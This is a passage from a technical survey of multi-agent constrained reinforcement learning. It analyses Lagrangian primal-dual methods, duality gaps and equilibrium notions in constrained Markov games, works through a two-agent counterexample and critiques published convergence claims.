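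The bound on overspending is false, even for one agent. In the single-agent example, the multiplier eventually hovers around 2, so the method alternates between the risky and the safe action. Half of the later draws exceed the budget by 1/2, so average overspending approaches 1/4 instead of 0. The other half stay within the budget, but the agent could gain 1 by mixing the two actions. The expected gain does tend to 0, but only because the risky policy earns 1 more than the constrained optimum and counts as a gain of −1. The multiplier updates control only the sum of spending minus budget over all iterations, so slack in one iteration cancels overspending in another.

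For a single agent, we can fix this by treating the random draw as part of the policy, since the mixture satisfies the budget on average and is nearly optimal. This doesn't work for several agents. *Constrained Phi-Equilibria* points out that a fair draw between the two equilibria in the table would satisfy the expected-gain bound exactly, but agent 2 can gain 1/3 by deviating from their mixture. Telling the agents which policy was drawn doesn't help if the budget still applies to the average, because agent 2 can overspend after one result and offset it with unused budget from the other.

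### Which notion suits which situation

If the agents have no signal that they all trust, as with vehicles from different manufacturers at an unmarked junction, the constrained Nash equilibrium is the appropriate notion. No efficient algorithm is known for finding one in general games, so we need the game to have further structure, such as a potential function.

If the agents do have a trusted signal, an ordinary correlated equilibrium that meets the budgets is worth looking for first. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* shows that every such equilibrium is also a constrained correlated equilibrium. In a one-shot game, a single linear program finds such an equilibrium or shows that none exists. It also needs less enforcement, because the agents have no reason to deviate even if they ignore their budgets. The lottery worth 3.5 in the two-agent game has this property. An agent told to choose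 1 would lower the reward from 3 to 2 by switching, and an agent told to choose 2 would lower it from 4 to 2. But at the constrained Nash equilibrium (0.71, 0.71), both agents would gain by exceeding their budgets.

When all agents have the same reward and share the constraints, solving the linear program for the CMDP over joint actions gives a constrained correlated equilibrium, even in Markov games with many states. This suits a fleet with one operator. When agents have conflicting rewards but share constraints, Ni and colleagues leave open whether finding any equilibrium is easier than it is with playerwise constraints. The grid of multipliers is practical for one-shot games with few agents and constraints.

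Coarse equilibria suit agents that can commit before they see the signal, for example by handing control to software that carries out the recommendation. They don't suit drivers at a traffic light, who can still decide to go after seeing the light. Regret-minimising agents with separate budgets can learn a coarse equilibrium without a mediator, but the guarantee covers only their average play. To reproduce that average later, they need a signal that picks one of the past rounds at random.

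Most of these methods also assume that we can list each agent's actions. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves that computing approximate correlated equilibria is PPAD-complete in games where each agent chooses a point in a polytope (a region bounded by linear inequalities), such as a division of traffic among routes. In such games, we can still efficiently approximate equilibria where agents cannot gain from a suitably limited family of modifications to their strategies.

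## Using multipliers, and when they fail

Multipliers let us reuse the efficient algorithms that exist for several kinds of unconstrained Markov game. We replace the safety constraint with a penalty weighted by a multiplier, solve the resulting unconstrained game, and adjust the multiplier until the agents satisfy the constraint. With a single agent, the duality gap is zero and the main problem is oscillation. With several independent agents, the gap can be positive, and then a suitable multiplier may not exist.

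### The primal-dual method for games

Take a shared cost c with budget b and fix a multiplier λ ≥ 0. The Lagrangian game has the same states, actions and transitions as the original game but no budget, and agent i's reward is

rᵢ(s, a) − λ c(s, a).

The name comes from Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*. They present the idea as new, but Hakami and Dehghan had already used the same construction for correlated equilibria in *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games*. The primal-dual method starts from some λ₀, often zero, and repeats two steps:

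1. Find an equilibrium πₜ of the Lagrangian game at λₜ.
2. Set λₜ₊₁ = max{0, λₜ + η (C(πₜ) − b)}, where η > 0 is a step size.

The second step is a projected gradient step. It raises the multiplier λ after the cost exceeds its limit and lowers λ after the cost falls below it. The projection (here the maximum with zero) keeps λ from becoming negative, and many versions also cap it from above. With playerwise constraints, each agent has its own multipliers for its own costs.

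If the method comes to rest at some π* and λ*, then π* is a constrained Nash equilibrium. Resting means that the update leaves λ* unchanged, so either the cost equals the budget, or there is slack and λ* is zero. In both cases λ*(b − C(π*)) = 0. Now let π′ be the profile after a feasible deviation by agent i. Then

Rᵢ(π′) ≤ Rᵢ(π′) + λ*(b − C(π′)) ≤ Rᵢ(π*) + λ*(b − C(π*)) = Rᵢ(π*).

The first inequality holds because π′ meets the budget, and the second because π* is an equilibrium of the Lagrangian game. The argument does not require convexity or a Slater condition. The difficulty is that the method may not converge.

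Step 1 is PPAD-hard in general, so the method is practical only for games with some structure. In a Markov potential game, there is a function Φ such that

Rᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Rᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every change of its policy. If all agents have the same reward, Φ is simply their common value. Alatur and colleagues show that Φ(π) − λC(π) is then a potential for the Lagrangian game, so algorithms for unconstrained potential games work at every price. They call the approach tempting, partly because earlier papers had reported good experimental results with it in cooperative games, though without guarantees.

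The Lagrangian game remains a potential game because all agents apply the same multiplier to the same cost. If their multipliers differ, it generally has no potential. A zero-sum game doesn't remain zero-sum even with a common multiplier, because the two rewards r − λc and −r − λc add up to −2λc.

### A run on the two-agent game

In the Lagrangian version of the two-agent game, both agents earn 3 if both choose action 1, 4 − λ if both choose action 2, and 2 if they differ. Suppose that step 1 always returns the equilibrium with the highest reward. This is "both choose 2" when λ is below 1 and "both choose 1" when λ is above 1. With η = 0.6, each round moves λ by 0.3:

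| Round | λ | Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | both choose 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9 | both choose 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.2 | both choose 1 | 3 | 0 |

From round 5 on, the two policies alternate forever. The average cost approaches 1/2, as the budget requires, but every second round costs 1. The average reward approaches 3.5, which is more than the 3.09 that independent agents can earn within the budget. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 1 but doesn't shrink the jump between the policies.

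The average cost meets the budget whenever the multipliers stay bounded. Each update raises λ by at least η(C(πₜ) − b), so adding up T rounds that start from λ = 0 gives

average cost − b ≤ λ_T / (ηT),

where λ_T is the multiplier after those rounds. In this run λ never exceeds 1.2, so the average cost after 100 rounds is at most 0.52. The inequality says nothing about any single round.

It is also unclear which policy the agents should use at the end. The policy from the last round either breaks the budget or earns a reward of 3. A policy drawn at random from all rounds breaks the budget about half the time. Averaging each agent's policies separately gives (1/2, 1/2), which has a cost of 1/4 and a reward of only 2.75, because the agents no longer match their choices. That profile also isn't an equilibrium, since either agent could raise the reward to 3 by always choosing action 2.

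The outcome depends on which equilibrium step 1 returns. When λ is below 2, the Lagrangian game has three equilibria: both agents choose 1, both choose 2, or each chooses 2 with probability 1/(3 − λ). Suppose the solver starts from the previous round's policies and keeps them while they remain an equilibrium. If it starts at "both choose 2", it stays there until λ exceeds 2, which takes more than 4/η rounds of constraint violation. It then moves to "both choose 1", which is an equilibrium for every value of λ, so the policies stop changing and λ falls back to zero. This version does converge to a constrained Nash equilibrium, with a reward of 3.

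### Why the method moves away from the best equilibrium

The best constrained equilibrium, x = y = √½, is also a possible resting point, because at λ = 3 − √2 ≈ 1.59 it is the mixed equilibrium of the Lagrangian game and its cost equals the budget. But if the solver always returns the mixed equilibrium, the method moves away from this point whenever λ is slightly off. The mixed equilibrium's cost is 1/(3 − λ)², which increases with λ. This is because a higher λ penalizes action 2 more, and an agent is then indifferent only if its partner chooses action 2 more often. So when λ is slightly above 1.59, the cost exceeds the budget and the update raises λ further, and when λ is slightly below, the cost is under the budget and the update lowers λ further.

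Small gradient steps don't help. Suppose the agents and the multiplier move at the same time, according to

x′ = (3 − λ)y − 1, y′ = (3 − λ)x − 1, λ′ = κ(xy − 1/2),

where a prime means the rate of change and κ sets the speed of the multiplier. Let u be the deviation of x + y from √2, and v the deviation of λ from 1.59. Close to the equilibrium, the difference x − y dies out, while u and v follow

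u′ = √2 u − √2 v, v′ = κu/√2.

The two eigenvalues of this system add up to √2, so at least one has a positive real part, and small errors grow whatever the value of κ.

A standard remedy in nonconvex optimization is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty for exceeding the cost limit. Near this equilibrium, the penalty replaces the multiplier λ with λ + ρ(xy − 1/2), which responds immediately to the current cost. The coefficient of u becomes √2 − ρ, so the best equilibrium attracts nearby profiles when ρ is above √2. This guarantee is only local, because "both choose 1" also attracts nearby profiles. The penalty is not a sum of rewards over steps, so standard solvers for Markov games don't apply directly, and the agents need a running estimate of the expected cost of their joint behaviour.

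For a single agent, regularisation can stop the oscillation. Lu and colleagues add regularisation terms to the dual problem. At the regularised solution, the remaining overspending equals the multiplier times a chosen weight, so a small weight keeps the overspending small. For independent agents, a small amount of regularisation may not be enough. Suppose we give each agent in the two-agent game a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy (a measure of randomness, at most 0.69 for two actions), and the solver maximises the common regularised reward. For τ below about 0.47, spending under the best policies still jumps from one side of the budget to the other as λ passes 1. Between about 0.47 and 1.27, a method with small steps settles at x = y = √½, but only because the game's symmetry lets the budget alone determine the result. For larger τ, the multiplier falls to zero and the agents stop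 at a profile that isn't an equilibrium. At τ = 2, both choose action 2 with probability 0.6, and either agent could gain by raising that probability.

### What the duality gap measures

For the two-agent game, the dual function D(λ) is the larger of 3 + λ/2 (both choose 1) and 4 − λ/2 (both choose 2). Its minimum is 3.5, at λ = 1. The best independent profile has value 4.5 − √2, so the duality gap is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Alatur and colleagues built the game to show such a gap, and they note that "both choose 2" solves the dual problem even though it violates the budget.

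The dual value 3.5 is also what the agents could earn with a common coin. This holds in general when all agents have the same reward:

1. For a fixed λ, maximising the Lagrangian over joint policies is an ordinary MDP whose actions are the joint actions.
2. This MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which names one joint action in each state. Each agent can carry out its part without any signal, so independent agents reach the same maximum. D(λ) is therefore the same for independent and for coordinated agents.
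3. For coordinated agents, the constrained problem is a CMDP, which has no duality gap under Slater's condition. The minimum of D(λ) is therefore the best reward that a coordinated joint policy can earn within the budget.

The duality gap is thus the reward that the agents lose because they can't coordinate their random choices. In one-shot potential games, the same argument applies to the potential, which is the expected value of a table over joint actions. The gap then measures lost potential, and the potential need not equal any agent's reward.

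The argument also shows that some games have no gap. If only one agent acts in each state, as in a board game, every stationary joint policy is a product policy, so there is no gap when the agents have identical rewards. If the agents act at the same time and there is one constraint, some optimal joint policy randomises in at most one state, between two joint actions. If those joint actions differ in only one agent's action, that agent can randomise alone and there is no gap. The two-agent game doesn't meet this condition, because its two joint actions are "both choose 1" and "both choose 2", which differ in both agents' actions.

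The gap also depends on the budget b. For a given cost k = xy, the reward 3 − (x + y) + 3k is highest at x = y = √k, where it is 3 − 2√k + 3k. This falls and then rises as k increases, so the best independent profile uses either none of the budget or all of it. Coordinated agents both choose 2 with probability b and earn 3 + b.

| Budget b | Best independent reward | Best coordinated reward | Gap |
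|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.44 | 3 | 3.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 3.09 | 3.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 3.52 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The proof that the duality gap is zero for a single agent relied on the best reward being a concave function of the budget. For independent agents, that function isn't concave here, and the dual problem replaces it with the straight line above it.

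The gap can remain even when each agent has its own constraint. Suppose we drop the shared budget and instead require each agent to choose action 2 with probability at most 1/2. Agents who randomise independently then earn at most 3, while agents who share a coin flip still earn 3.5 within both limits, so the gap is 0.5. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (2024) studies static potential games with separate constraints like these, and its algorithm uses a regularised Lagrangian.

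### Does the strong Slater condition help?

The two-agent game satisfies the strong Slater condition, with slack equal to the budget. In the table, the slack and the gap both increase from 0.25 to 0.44, so more slack doesn't mean a smaller gap.

What the condition does is keep the multiplier bounded. Let π be a Nash equilibrium of the Lagrangian game, and suppose agent i can switch to a policy that brings the cost down to b − σ or less. Let π′ be the profile after the switch. Since the switch isn't profitable,

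C(π) ≤ b − σ + (Rᵢ(π) − Rᵢ(π′))/λ.

Once λ exceeds 1/σ times the largest possible difference in reward, every equilibrium of the Lagrangian game has a cost below the budget, so the update lowers λ. In the two-agent game, rewards differ by at most 2 and σ is 1/2, so the update lowers λ whenever it is above 4. When the multipliers stay bounded, the average cost meets the budget in the long run.

Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025), in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint*, claim much more. They propose the strong Slater condition to get around the counterexample of Alatur and colleagues. Their Theorem 1 states that strong duality, meaning a zero gap, holds for every Markov potential game with a shared constraint that satisfies this condition. The two-agent game qualifies because it has one state, a common reward, a shared budget of 1/2 and a slack of 1/2, and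 it fits their discounted setting with γ = 0. Its constrained optimum is 3.09 but its dual value is 3.5, so the theorem is false for independent policies, the class in which they define a Nash equilibrium.

The error lies in the class of policies. Their proof works with the probability distributions over whole episodes that the policies produce, and it asserts that these distributions form a convex set. The claim is true in two other settings:

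| Policies the agents may use | Is the set of distributions convex? | Result in the two-agent game |
|---|---|---|
| Any joint policy, with a common signal | yes | optimum 3.5, dual 3.5 |
| One agent's policies, with the other fixed at 0.71 | yes | optimum 3.09, dual 3.09 |
| Independent policies of both agents | no | optimum 3.09, dual 3.5 |

Allowing joint policies would rescue the theorem for identical rewards, but the optimal policy would then be a lottery and not a Nash equilibrium.

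Feng and colleagues also give convergence rates for a primal-dual algorithm. Most of their analysis uses duality only for one deviating agent at a time, where it does hold. In each round, the algorithm finds an approximate Nash equilibrium of the Lagrangian game and updates λ. At the end, it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. They state that the expected gain from a feasible deviation and the expected constraint violation both shrink like 1/√T, up to the solver's error, and that roughly 1/ε⁵ samples are enough for an error of ε.

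The two-agent game contradicts the bound on overspending. With an exact solver that picks the better equilibrium and a step size of 1/√T, the multiplier takes about 2√T rounds to reach 1, and the policies alternate from then on. The expected overspending of a random draw is about 1/4 + 1/(2√T). For T = 10,000 this is 0.255, but the bound is only about 0.16 with a horizon factor of 1. The bound on the expected gain holds, but as in the single-agent example, a policy that breaks the budget counts as a negative gain.

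The error in the proof is in its comparison of λₜ with a reference multiplier. One step sums inequalities over all rounds, which is valid only if the reference stays fixed, but a later step sets the reference separately in each round, depending on whether that round's policy meets the budget. With a fixed reference, the inequalities control only the sum of spending minus budget, and Chen, Ma and Zhou's bound has the same flaw.

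Feng and colleagues also propose a second update rule, which draws later rounds with a higher probability and is meant to improve both rates by a factor of log T. This rule doesn't avoid the problem, because the later rounds alternate too. Their procedure for checking the strong Slater condition is still useful. It extends the two-agent zero-sum test to larger games by treating all the other agents as a single opponent. Passing the test is enough to establish the condition, because separate agents can't raise the cost more than a single opponent can.

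### Playing the whole sequence

In Das and colleagues' method, the agents play the sequence of policies that the run produces, rather than a single policy extracted from it. In each epoch of T₀ steps, they play an equilibrium of the current Lagrangian game, then update the multipliers from the costs they observed during that epoch. The resulting policy is nonstationary, meaning it may depend on the time step as well as the state.

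They measure rewards and costs by their long-run averages and make four assumptions:

- a solver returns a stationary Nash equilibrium of any Lagrangian game that arises,
- the strong Slater condition holds,
- rewards are bounded, and the cost at each step differs from the budget by at most B,
- the average reward and cost observed in an epoch are unbiased estimates of the long-run averages of that epoch's policies.

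Under these assumptions, the paper states that the long-run average cost meets the budget with probability 1 and that the sequence of policies is a nonstationary ε-equilibrium with ε = ηB²/2. The cost guarantee is stronger than a limit on expected cost because it holds for almost every individual run. The paper leaves open how long the method takes and explicitly doesn't claim that the policies converge to a stationary equilibrium.

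The bound on ε comes from the multiplier update. For one constraint, squaring both sides gives

λₖ₊₁² ≤ λₖ² + η²B² − 2ηλₖ(b − observed cost).

Summing this over many epochs shows that the long-run average of λₖ(b − cost) is at most ηB²/2. Because the agents play an equilibrium of the Lagrangian game in each epoch, an agent's reward plus λₖ(b − cost) is at least what its best feasible deviation would earn. So the long-run average gain from feasible deviations is at most ηB²/2.

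In the two-agent game, the agents would alternate between "both choose 1" and "both choose 2". They earn 3.5 on average at an average cost of 1/2, and no joint policy within the budget earns more, so the sequence is an equilibrium. It earns more than any stationary independent profile because the epoch number coordinates the agents' choices, as a shared coin flip would. The agents have to keep their clocks and multipliers synchronised and pick the same equilibrium whenever there are several.

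Whether alternating is acceptable depends on what the cost represents. It works well if the cost is energy drawn from a large battery, but not if the cost is collisions, because a collision in every second epoch does the same harm even if the epochs in between have none. The step size also involves a trade-off. With η = 0.01, ε is only 0.00125, but if λ starts at zero, the agents exceed the cost limit for the first 200 epochs.

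Das and colleagues' definition of equilibrium allows a deviating agent any policy that meets the budget on average over time, but their proof considers only deviations that meet it in every epoch. The difference matters if the multiplier swings widely. At a mixed equilibrium of the Lagrangian game, an agent gains exactly λ in reward for each extra unit of cost. In the two-agent game, a solver that switches among the three equilibria can hold λ near 1 for long stretches and near 1.8 for others. If it returns the mixed equilibrium in many epochs of both kinds, an agent can choose action 2 less often when λ is 1 and more often when λ is 1.8. Each unit of cost moved this way raises the agent's total reward by 0.8 and leaves the average cost unchanged, however small η is. The stated result therefore needs a further condition, for example that the multiplier converges.

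The equilibrium test also holds the other agents' sequence of policies fixed. When the method runs, though, one agent's deviation changes the observed costs, which change the multipliers and then everyone's later policies. The theorem doesn't rule out that an agent that understands the update rule might gain by influencing the multipliers.

The assumption about the solver is the most demanding, but it is realistic for potential games with a common multiplier. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to playerwise constraints whose costs depend on the other agents. Each agent updates its own multipliers from its own observations, and the result is again a nonstationary equilibrium. But with separate multipliers, the Lagrangian game may have no potential even if the original game has one.

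### Correlated equilibria

If the agents have a common signal, step 1 can look for a correlated equilibrium of the Lagrangian game, which is easy to compute when the horizon is finite. Chen, Ma and Zhou's algorithm does this, giving each agent its own multipliers, capping them at a level that depends on the slack in the Slater condition, and using a step size of 1/√T. For step 1 they suggest V-learning, a decentralised algorithm that finds an ε-correlated equilibrium of an unconstrained game from roughly H⁵SA²/ε² samples. Repeating it for a number of rounds proportional to H⁴/ε² gives their total of H⁹SA²/ε⁴ samples.

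Their duality theorem is sound because it concerns one agent at a time. For any fixed joint policy π, each agent's problem of finding its best feasible modification has no duality gap if some modification keeps the agent strictly within its budgets. The proof shows that the distributions over episodes that one agent can produce by modifying its own recommendations form a convex, compact set. The theorem doesn't imply that the algorithm's random draw meets the budgets, and the previous section showed that the draw may exceed them.

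In the two-agent game, the algorithm can succeed immediately or alternate forever. The coin-toss lottery is a correlated equilibrium of the Lagrangian game even at λ = 0, and it uses exactly the whole budget. If the solver returns this lottery, the multiplier never changes and the agents earn 3.5. If the solver returns the best deterministic equilibrium instead, the policies alternate as before. The agents can still use the common signal to draw one of the rounds each time they play. Over many rounds, this reproduces the same lottery, and the budget holds on average over the draw.

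This repair works for all games with identical rewards and shared constraints if the solver returns the best joint policy for each multiplier value. The method is then the single-agent method applied to the CMDP over joint actions. With a step size of 1/√T, the mixture of the policies from all T rounds approaches the best coordinated policy, and the errors in reward and cost shrink at a rate of 1/√T. When rewards conflict, the repair can fail because a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium.

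### Games where the price settles

In some static games, the equilibrium responds smoothly to the multiplier and the method converges. In Facchinei and Kanzow's example, the agents' targets of 1 and 1/2 add up to more than the shared limit of 1. With a multiplier of λ, the agents choose x₁ = 1 − λ/2 and x₂ = 1/2 − λ/2, so their total use is 3/2 − λ. The update becomes λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(1/2 − λₜ). With η = 1/2, the multiplier goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and its distance from 1/2 halves in every round. The agents' choices converge to (3/4, 1/4), the variational equilibrium.

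The same happens in every strongly monotone game with linear shared constraints Ax ≤ b. Let F(x) be the vector of the agents' marginal payoffs with their signs reversed. The game is strongly monotone if, for some m > 0,

(F(x) − F(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ m |x − x′|² for all x and x′.

Let each agent choose from a closed convex set, and let x(λ) be the equilibrium of the Lagrangian game, which is unique. Combining the equilibrium conditions at two prices gives

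(λ − λ′) · (A x(λ) − A x(λ′)) ≤ −m |x(λ) − x(λ′)|².

With a single constraint, this means that raising the multiplier never increases the use of the resource. In the two-agent game, however, resource use at the mixed equilibrium rises with the multiplier.

The inequality also yields a rate. Let x* be the variational equilibrium with multipliers λ*, and let |A| be the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. With the step size η = m/|A|², each round reduces the squared distance between λₜ and λ* by at least (m/|A|)² |xₜ − x*|². These reductions can't add up to more than the initial squared distance. The policies therefore converge to x*, and within T rounds at least one of them is within

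|A| |λ₀ − λ*| / (m √T)

of it. This covers the policies themselves, so the agents need neither a random draw nor a common signal. The calculation assumes that step 1 is exact. *Randomized Lagrangian Stochastic Approximation for Large-Scale Constrained Stochastic Nash Games* (2023) treats monotone games in which agents see only noisy versions of their objectives and face many, possibly nonlinear, constraints. It traces such methods back to work by Jiang and Xu in 2008 on strongly monotone problems.

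These results don't carry over to constrained Markov games, even those with one state. When an agent randomises over finitely many actions, its expected reward is linear in its own probabilities, so its marginal payoffs stay the same when it alone changes its policy. The left side of the definition is then zero for that change, so the game can't be strongly monotone. Regularisation can make it strongly monotone, but the agents then reach an equilibrium of the regularised game.

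## Learning in potential games without multipliers

In a Markov potential game with shared constraints, agents can look for an equilibrium without adding the cost to the reward through a multiplier. They start from a profile within the budget and stay within it as they change their policies, using the potential Φ to measure progress. This avoids the duality gap. It also avoids a problem that can occur without a gap, which is that the Lagrangian may not distinguish equilibria from other profiles. Alatur and colleagues show this by changing the reward for mismatched actions in the two-agent game from 2 to 3, which closes the gap. At the optimal multiplier, every profile then has the same Lagrangian value, including (1/2, 1/2), which isn't an equilibrium.

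### Why the highest feasible potential is an equilibrium

A feasible profile π* with the highest potential Φ is a constrained Nash equilibrium, by the same argument as for agents with a common reward. A profitable feasible deviation from π* would lead to a feasible profile with a higher Φ, which is impossible.

Finding π* directly is difficult because the agents usually don't know Φ, and even if they did, they would have to maximise a nonconvex function over a nonconvex set. The algorithms below therefore only look for some equilibrium, which can be much worse than the best one. For example, if the reward for both choosing action 2 in the two-agent game were 100 instead of 4, (0, 0) would still be an equilibrium with a reward of 3, although independent agents could get about 51 within the budget.

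### Taking turns

Alatur and colleagues call their algorithm CA-CMPG, for coordinate ascent in constrained Markov potential games. For m agents with a known model, it works as follows:

1. Start from a feasible profile.
2. For each agent, hold the others' policies fixed and compute a feasible policy whose value is within ε/2 of the agent's best feasible response. This means solving one CMDP per agent.
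3. If the largest gain exceeds ε/2, let that agent adopt its new policy, and return to step 2.
4. If no gain exceeds ε/2, stop.

When the algorithm stops, each agent can gain at most ε/2 by switching to the policy it has just computed, and that policy is at most ε/2 worse than the agent's best response. The profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium.

The potential limits the number of rounds. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the horizon is H steps, changing one agent's policy changes that agent's value, and hence Φ, by at most H. We can turn the starting profile into any other by changing the m policies one at a time, so Φ can rise by at most mH in total. Each adopted policy raises Φ by more than ε/2, so there are at most 2mH/ε rounds. For two agents, a horizon of 6 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 240. If all agents have the same reward, Φ is their shared value and can rise by at most H, so 2H/ε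 rounds are enough.

In the two-agent game, the algorithm stops immediately if it starts at the equilibrium (0, 0), where the reward is 3, because neither agent can reach the better point (0.71, 0.71) by changing only its own policy. Other starting points can also miss the best equilibrium. From (0.4, 0.4), one agent moves to 1 and the other to 1/2, again with a reward of 3. From (0.5, 0.7), agent 1 moves to 0.714 and the algorithm stops with a reward of 3.086. With exact best responses, the algorithm reaches the best equilibrium only if one agent already chooses action 2 with probability √½.

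### Why intermediate policies must stay feasible

Many CMDP solvers return policies that slightly exceed the budget, and coordinate ascent can then get stuck outside the feasible region. Suppose the agents in the two-agent game have reached (1, 0.55), where the cost is 0.55 and the reward is 3.10. Agent 1 can restore feasibility by reducing x to 0.909, which lowers the reward to 3.04, and agent 2 can do so by reducing y to 0.5, which lowers it to 3. Neither change increases the reward, so the algorithm stops at a profile that exceeds the budget. If it accepted changes that restore feasibility but lower the reward, the potential could fall, and the bound on the number of rounds would no longer hold.

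The algorithm also needs a feasible starting policy. With one shared cost, this is easy to find by treating all agents as one controller and minimising the cost, ignoring rewards. This unconstrained MDP has a deterministic solution, which the agents can carry out independently. In the two-agent game, the solution is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and coordinate ascent ends with a reward of 3 from each of them.

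With several shared costs, finding a feasible start is NP-hard in general. Alatur and colleagues describe a special case in which each agent has its own state and each cost is a sum of the agents' individual costs. They propose that each agent minimise the largest of its own costs, but this can fail when there are two constraints. Suppose agent 1 can incur costs of (3, 0) or (2, 2), agent 2 can incur (0, 3) or (2, 2), and both budgets are 3. Each agent would choose (2, 2), and the total of (4, 4) would exceed both budgets, although (3, 0) and (0, 3) together would meet them. A linear program over all the agents' occupancy measures finds a feasible start in this special case whenever one exists, because the total costs are linear in those measures.

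### Learning the model

When the agents don't know the transition probabilities, they have to estimate both their best responses and the resulting gains. Alatur and colleagues add these estimates to the algorithm and derive two bounds on the number of transition samples it needs in games with one constraint. Both bounds assume that the agents know the rewards and costs.

With a generative model (a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and action), the number of samples grows as 1/(ε³ζ²), where ζ is the slack in the strong Slater condition. The number of rounds contributes a factor of 1/ε, and solving each CMDP contributes 1/ε². The bound grows with the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, so it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of agents unless the number of states does.

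Without a simulator, the agents learn by running policies in the environment. Each agent uses a safe-exploration method for CMDPs to keep these policies within the budget with high probability. The number of samples then grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving ε multiplies it by 32, compared with 8 in the simulator case. Each agent also needs to know a strictly feasible policy every time it solves a CMDP. The current profile may not provide one, since an earlier best response may have used up the budget. In the two-agent game, always choosing action 1 is strictly feasible whatever the other agent does, but many games have no such policy.

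Alatur and colleagues test the version with known transitions in two small games. In the first, two agents move through a 4 × 4 grid for six steps, and both earn the sum of their individual rewards. Meeting on any cell other than the start or the target counts as one collision, and the budget is 0.1 collisions. Over 20 runs, the agents start with no collisions and converge to policies under which they collide with a probability of about 0.1. A solution of the dual problem always produces one collision.

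In the second, eight agents choose among four actions over two steps, and an action's reward rises with the number of agents who choose it. The cost is 1 if more than half choose the same action in the unsafe state at the first step, and the budget is 0.5. Over 50 runs, the agents' gains shrink to zero. In the unsafe state at the first step, the agents split equally between the two actions with the highest rewards.

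The description of this budget doesn't fit the result. The game starts in the unsafe state only half the time, so the expected cost can't exceed 0.5. The constraint would therefore have no effect, and the agents would all choose the action with the highest reward. The experiment may have measured the cost only for runs that start in the unsafe state.

### Moving at the same time

Coordinate ascent requires the other agents to stand still while one agent learns. Jordan and colleagues remove this requirement with iProxCMPG, an independent learning algorithm in which each agent observes only the state and its own actions, rewards and costs. It solves a sequence of easier problems. Given the current profile πₜ, the next one should

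maximise Φ(π) − |π − πₜ|²/(2η)

subject to C(π) + |π − πₜ|²/(2η) + β ≤ b,

where η controls how far the agents may move and β is a small safety margin. If η is small enough, the quadratic terms outweigh the curvature of Φ and C. The objective is then strongly concave and the feasible region convex, so the problem has a single solution that gradient methods can find.

We can solve these problems by hand for the two-agent game. We set η = 1/6, measure distance in x and y, and neglect β. Starting from (0.6, 0.6), both agents' probabilities rise to 0.680, 0.704 and then 0.707, which is the best equilibrium. Starting from (0.3, 0.3), they fall to 0.267, 0.2, 0.067 and then 0, where the reward is 3. The outcome still depends on the starting point, but the agents can now change their policies together.

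This also changes which equilibria the learning can stop at. Coordinate ascent stops at (1, 1/2) because neither agent can gain alone. The proximal method continues from there, because reducing x and increasing y together raises the reward within the budget. It can stop only at points that satisfy the optimality conditions for maximising Φ over the feasible region, which use one multiplier for the shared cost. In the two-agent game, the only equilibria that satisfy these conditions are (0, 0), (1/3, 1/3) and (√½, √½), where the agents' multipliers are equal.

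The agents solve each of these problems approximately by taking many small steps at the same time:

1. Every agent estimates the shared cost of the current profile.
2. If the cost is within the budget, allowing for β and a tolerance that shrinks over time, each agent changes its policy in the direction that raises its own reward. Otherwise, each agent changes its policy in the direction that lowers the cost.
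3. In both cases, each agent also moves slightly back towards its part of πₜ.

The agents don't need to know Φ, because each agent's reward has the same gradient as Φ with respect to that agent's policy. The squared distance also splits into one term per agent, so the agents' simultaneous steps add up to a gradient step on the joint problem. After each series of steps, the agents randomly pick one of the later profiles that passed the cost test. They all have to pick the same one, so they need a shared random number, which is a small departure from independent learning.

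### What the proximal method guarantees

If the agents solved each problem exactly, the potential Φ would rise by at least |πₜ₊₁ − πₜ|²/(2η) in every round after the first. Since Φ is bounded, the steps from πₜ to πₜ₊₁ can't all be large, and within about 1/ε² rounds at least one has a length of order ε. The quadratic terms then almost vanish, so the new profile nearly satisfies the optimality conditions for the original budget. It also nearly satisfies the conditions for each agent's CMDP with the other agents' policies fixed. Although a CMDP isn't convex in the policy, a policy that nearly satisfies these conditions is nearly optimal, so the profile is an approximate equilibrium.

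With exact gradients, each of the roughly 1/ε² rounds needs about 1/ε² small steps, which makes 1/ε⁴ in total. With sampled gradients, the bound rises to 1/ε⁷ episodes. The agents must keep trying every action with a small probability, which makes the gradient estimates noisier as ε shrinks and increases the number of steps per round to about 1/ε³. Each step also needs about 1/ε² episodes to estimate the cost. Improving the accuracy from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the bound by ten million. Jordan and colleagues cite a rate of 1/ε⁵ for independent learning without constraints.

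Both bounds assume a strictly feasible start and a uniform Slater condition. The condition requires a single ζ > 0 such that, for every strictly feasible profile π′, there is a profile π for which C(π) + |π − π′|²/(2η) is at least ζ below the budget. This rules out games where the agents can get stuck just below the budget with no nearby way to lower the cost. The two-agent game satisfies the condition with ζ = 1/14 for η = 1/6. The bounds also require that every state the agents might visit has a positive probability of being the initial state.

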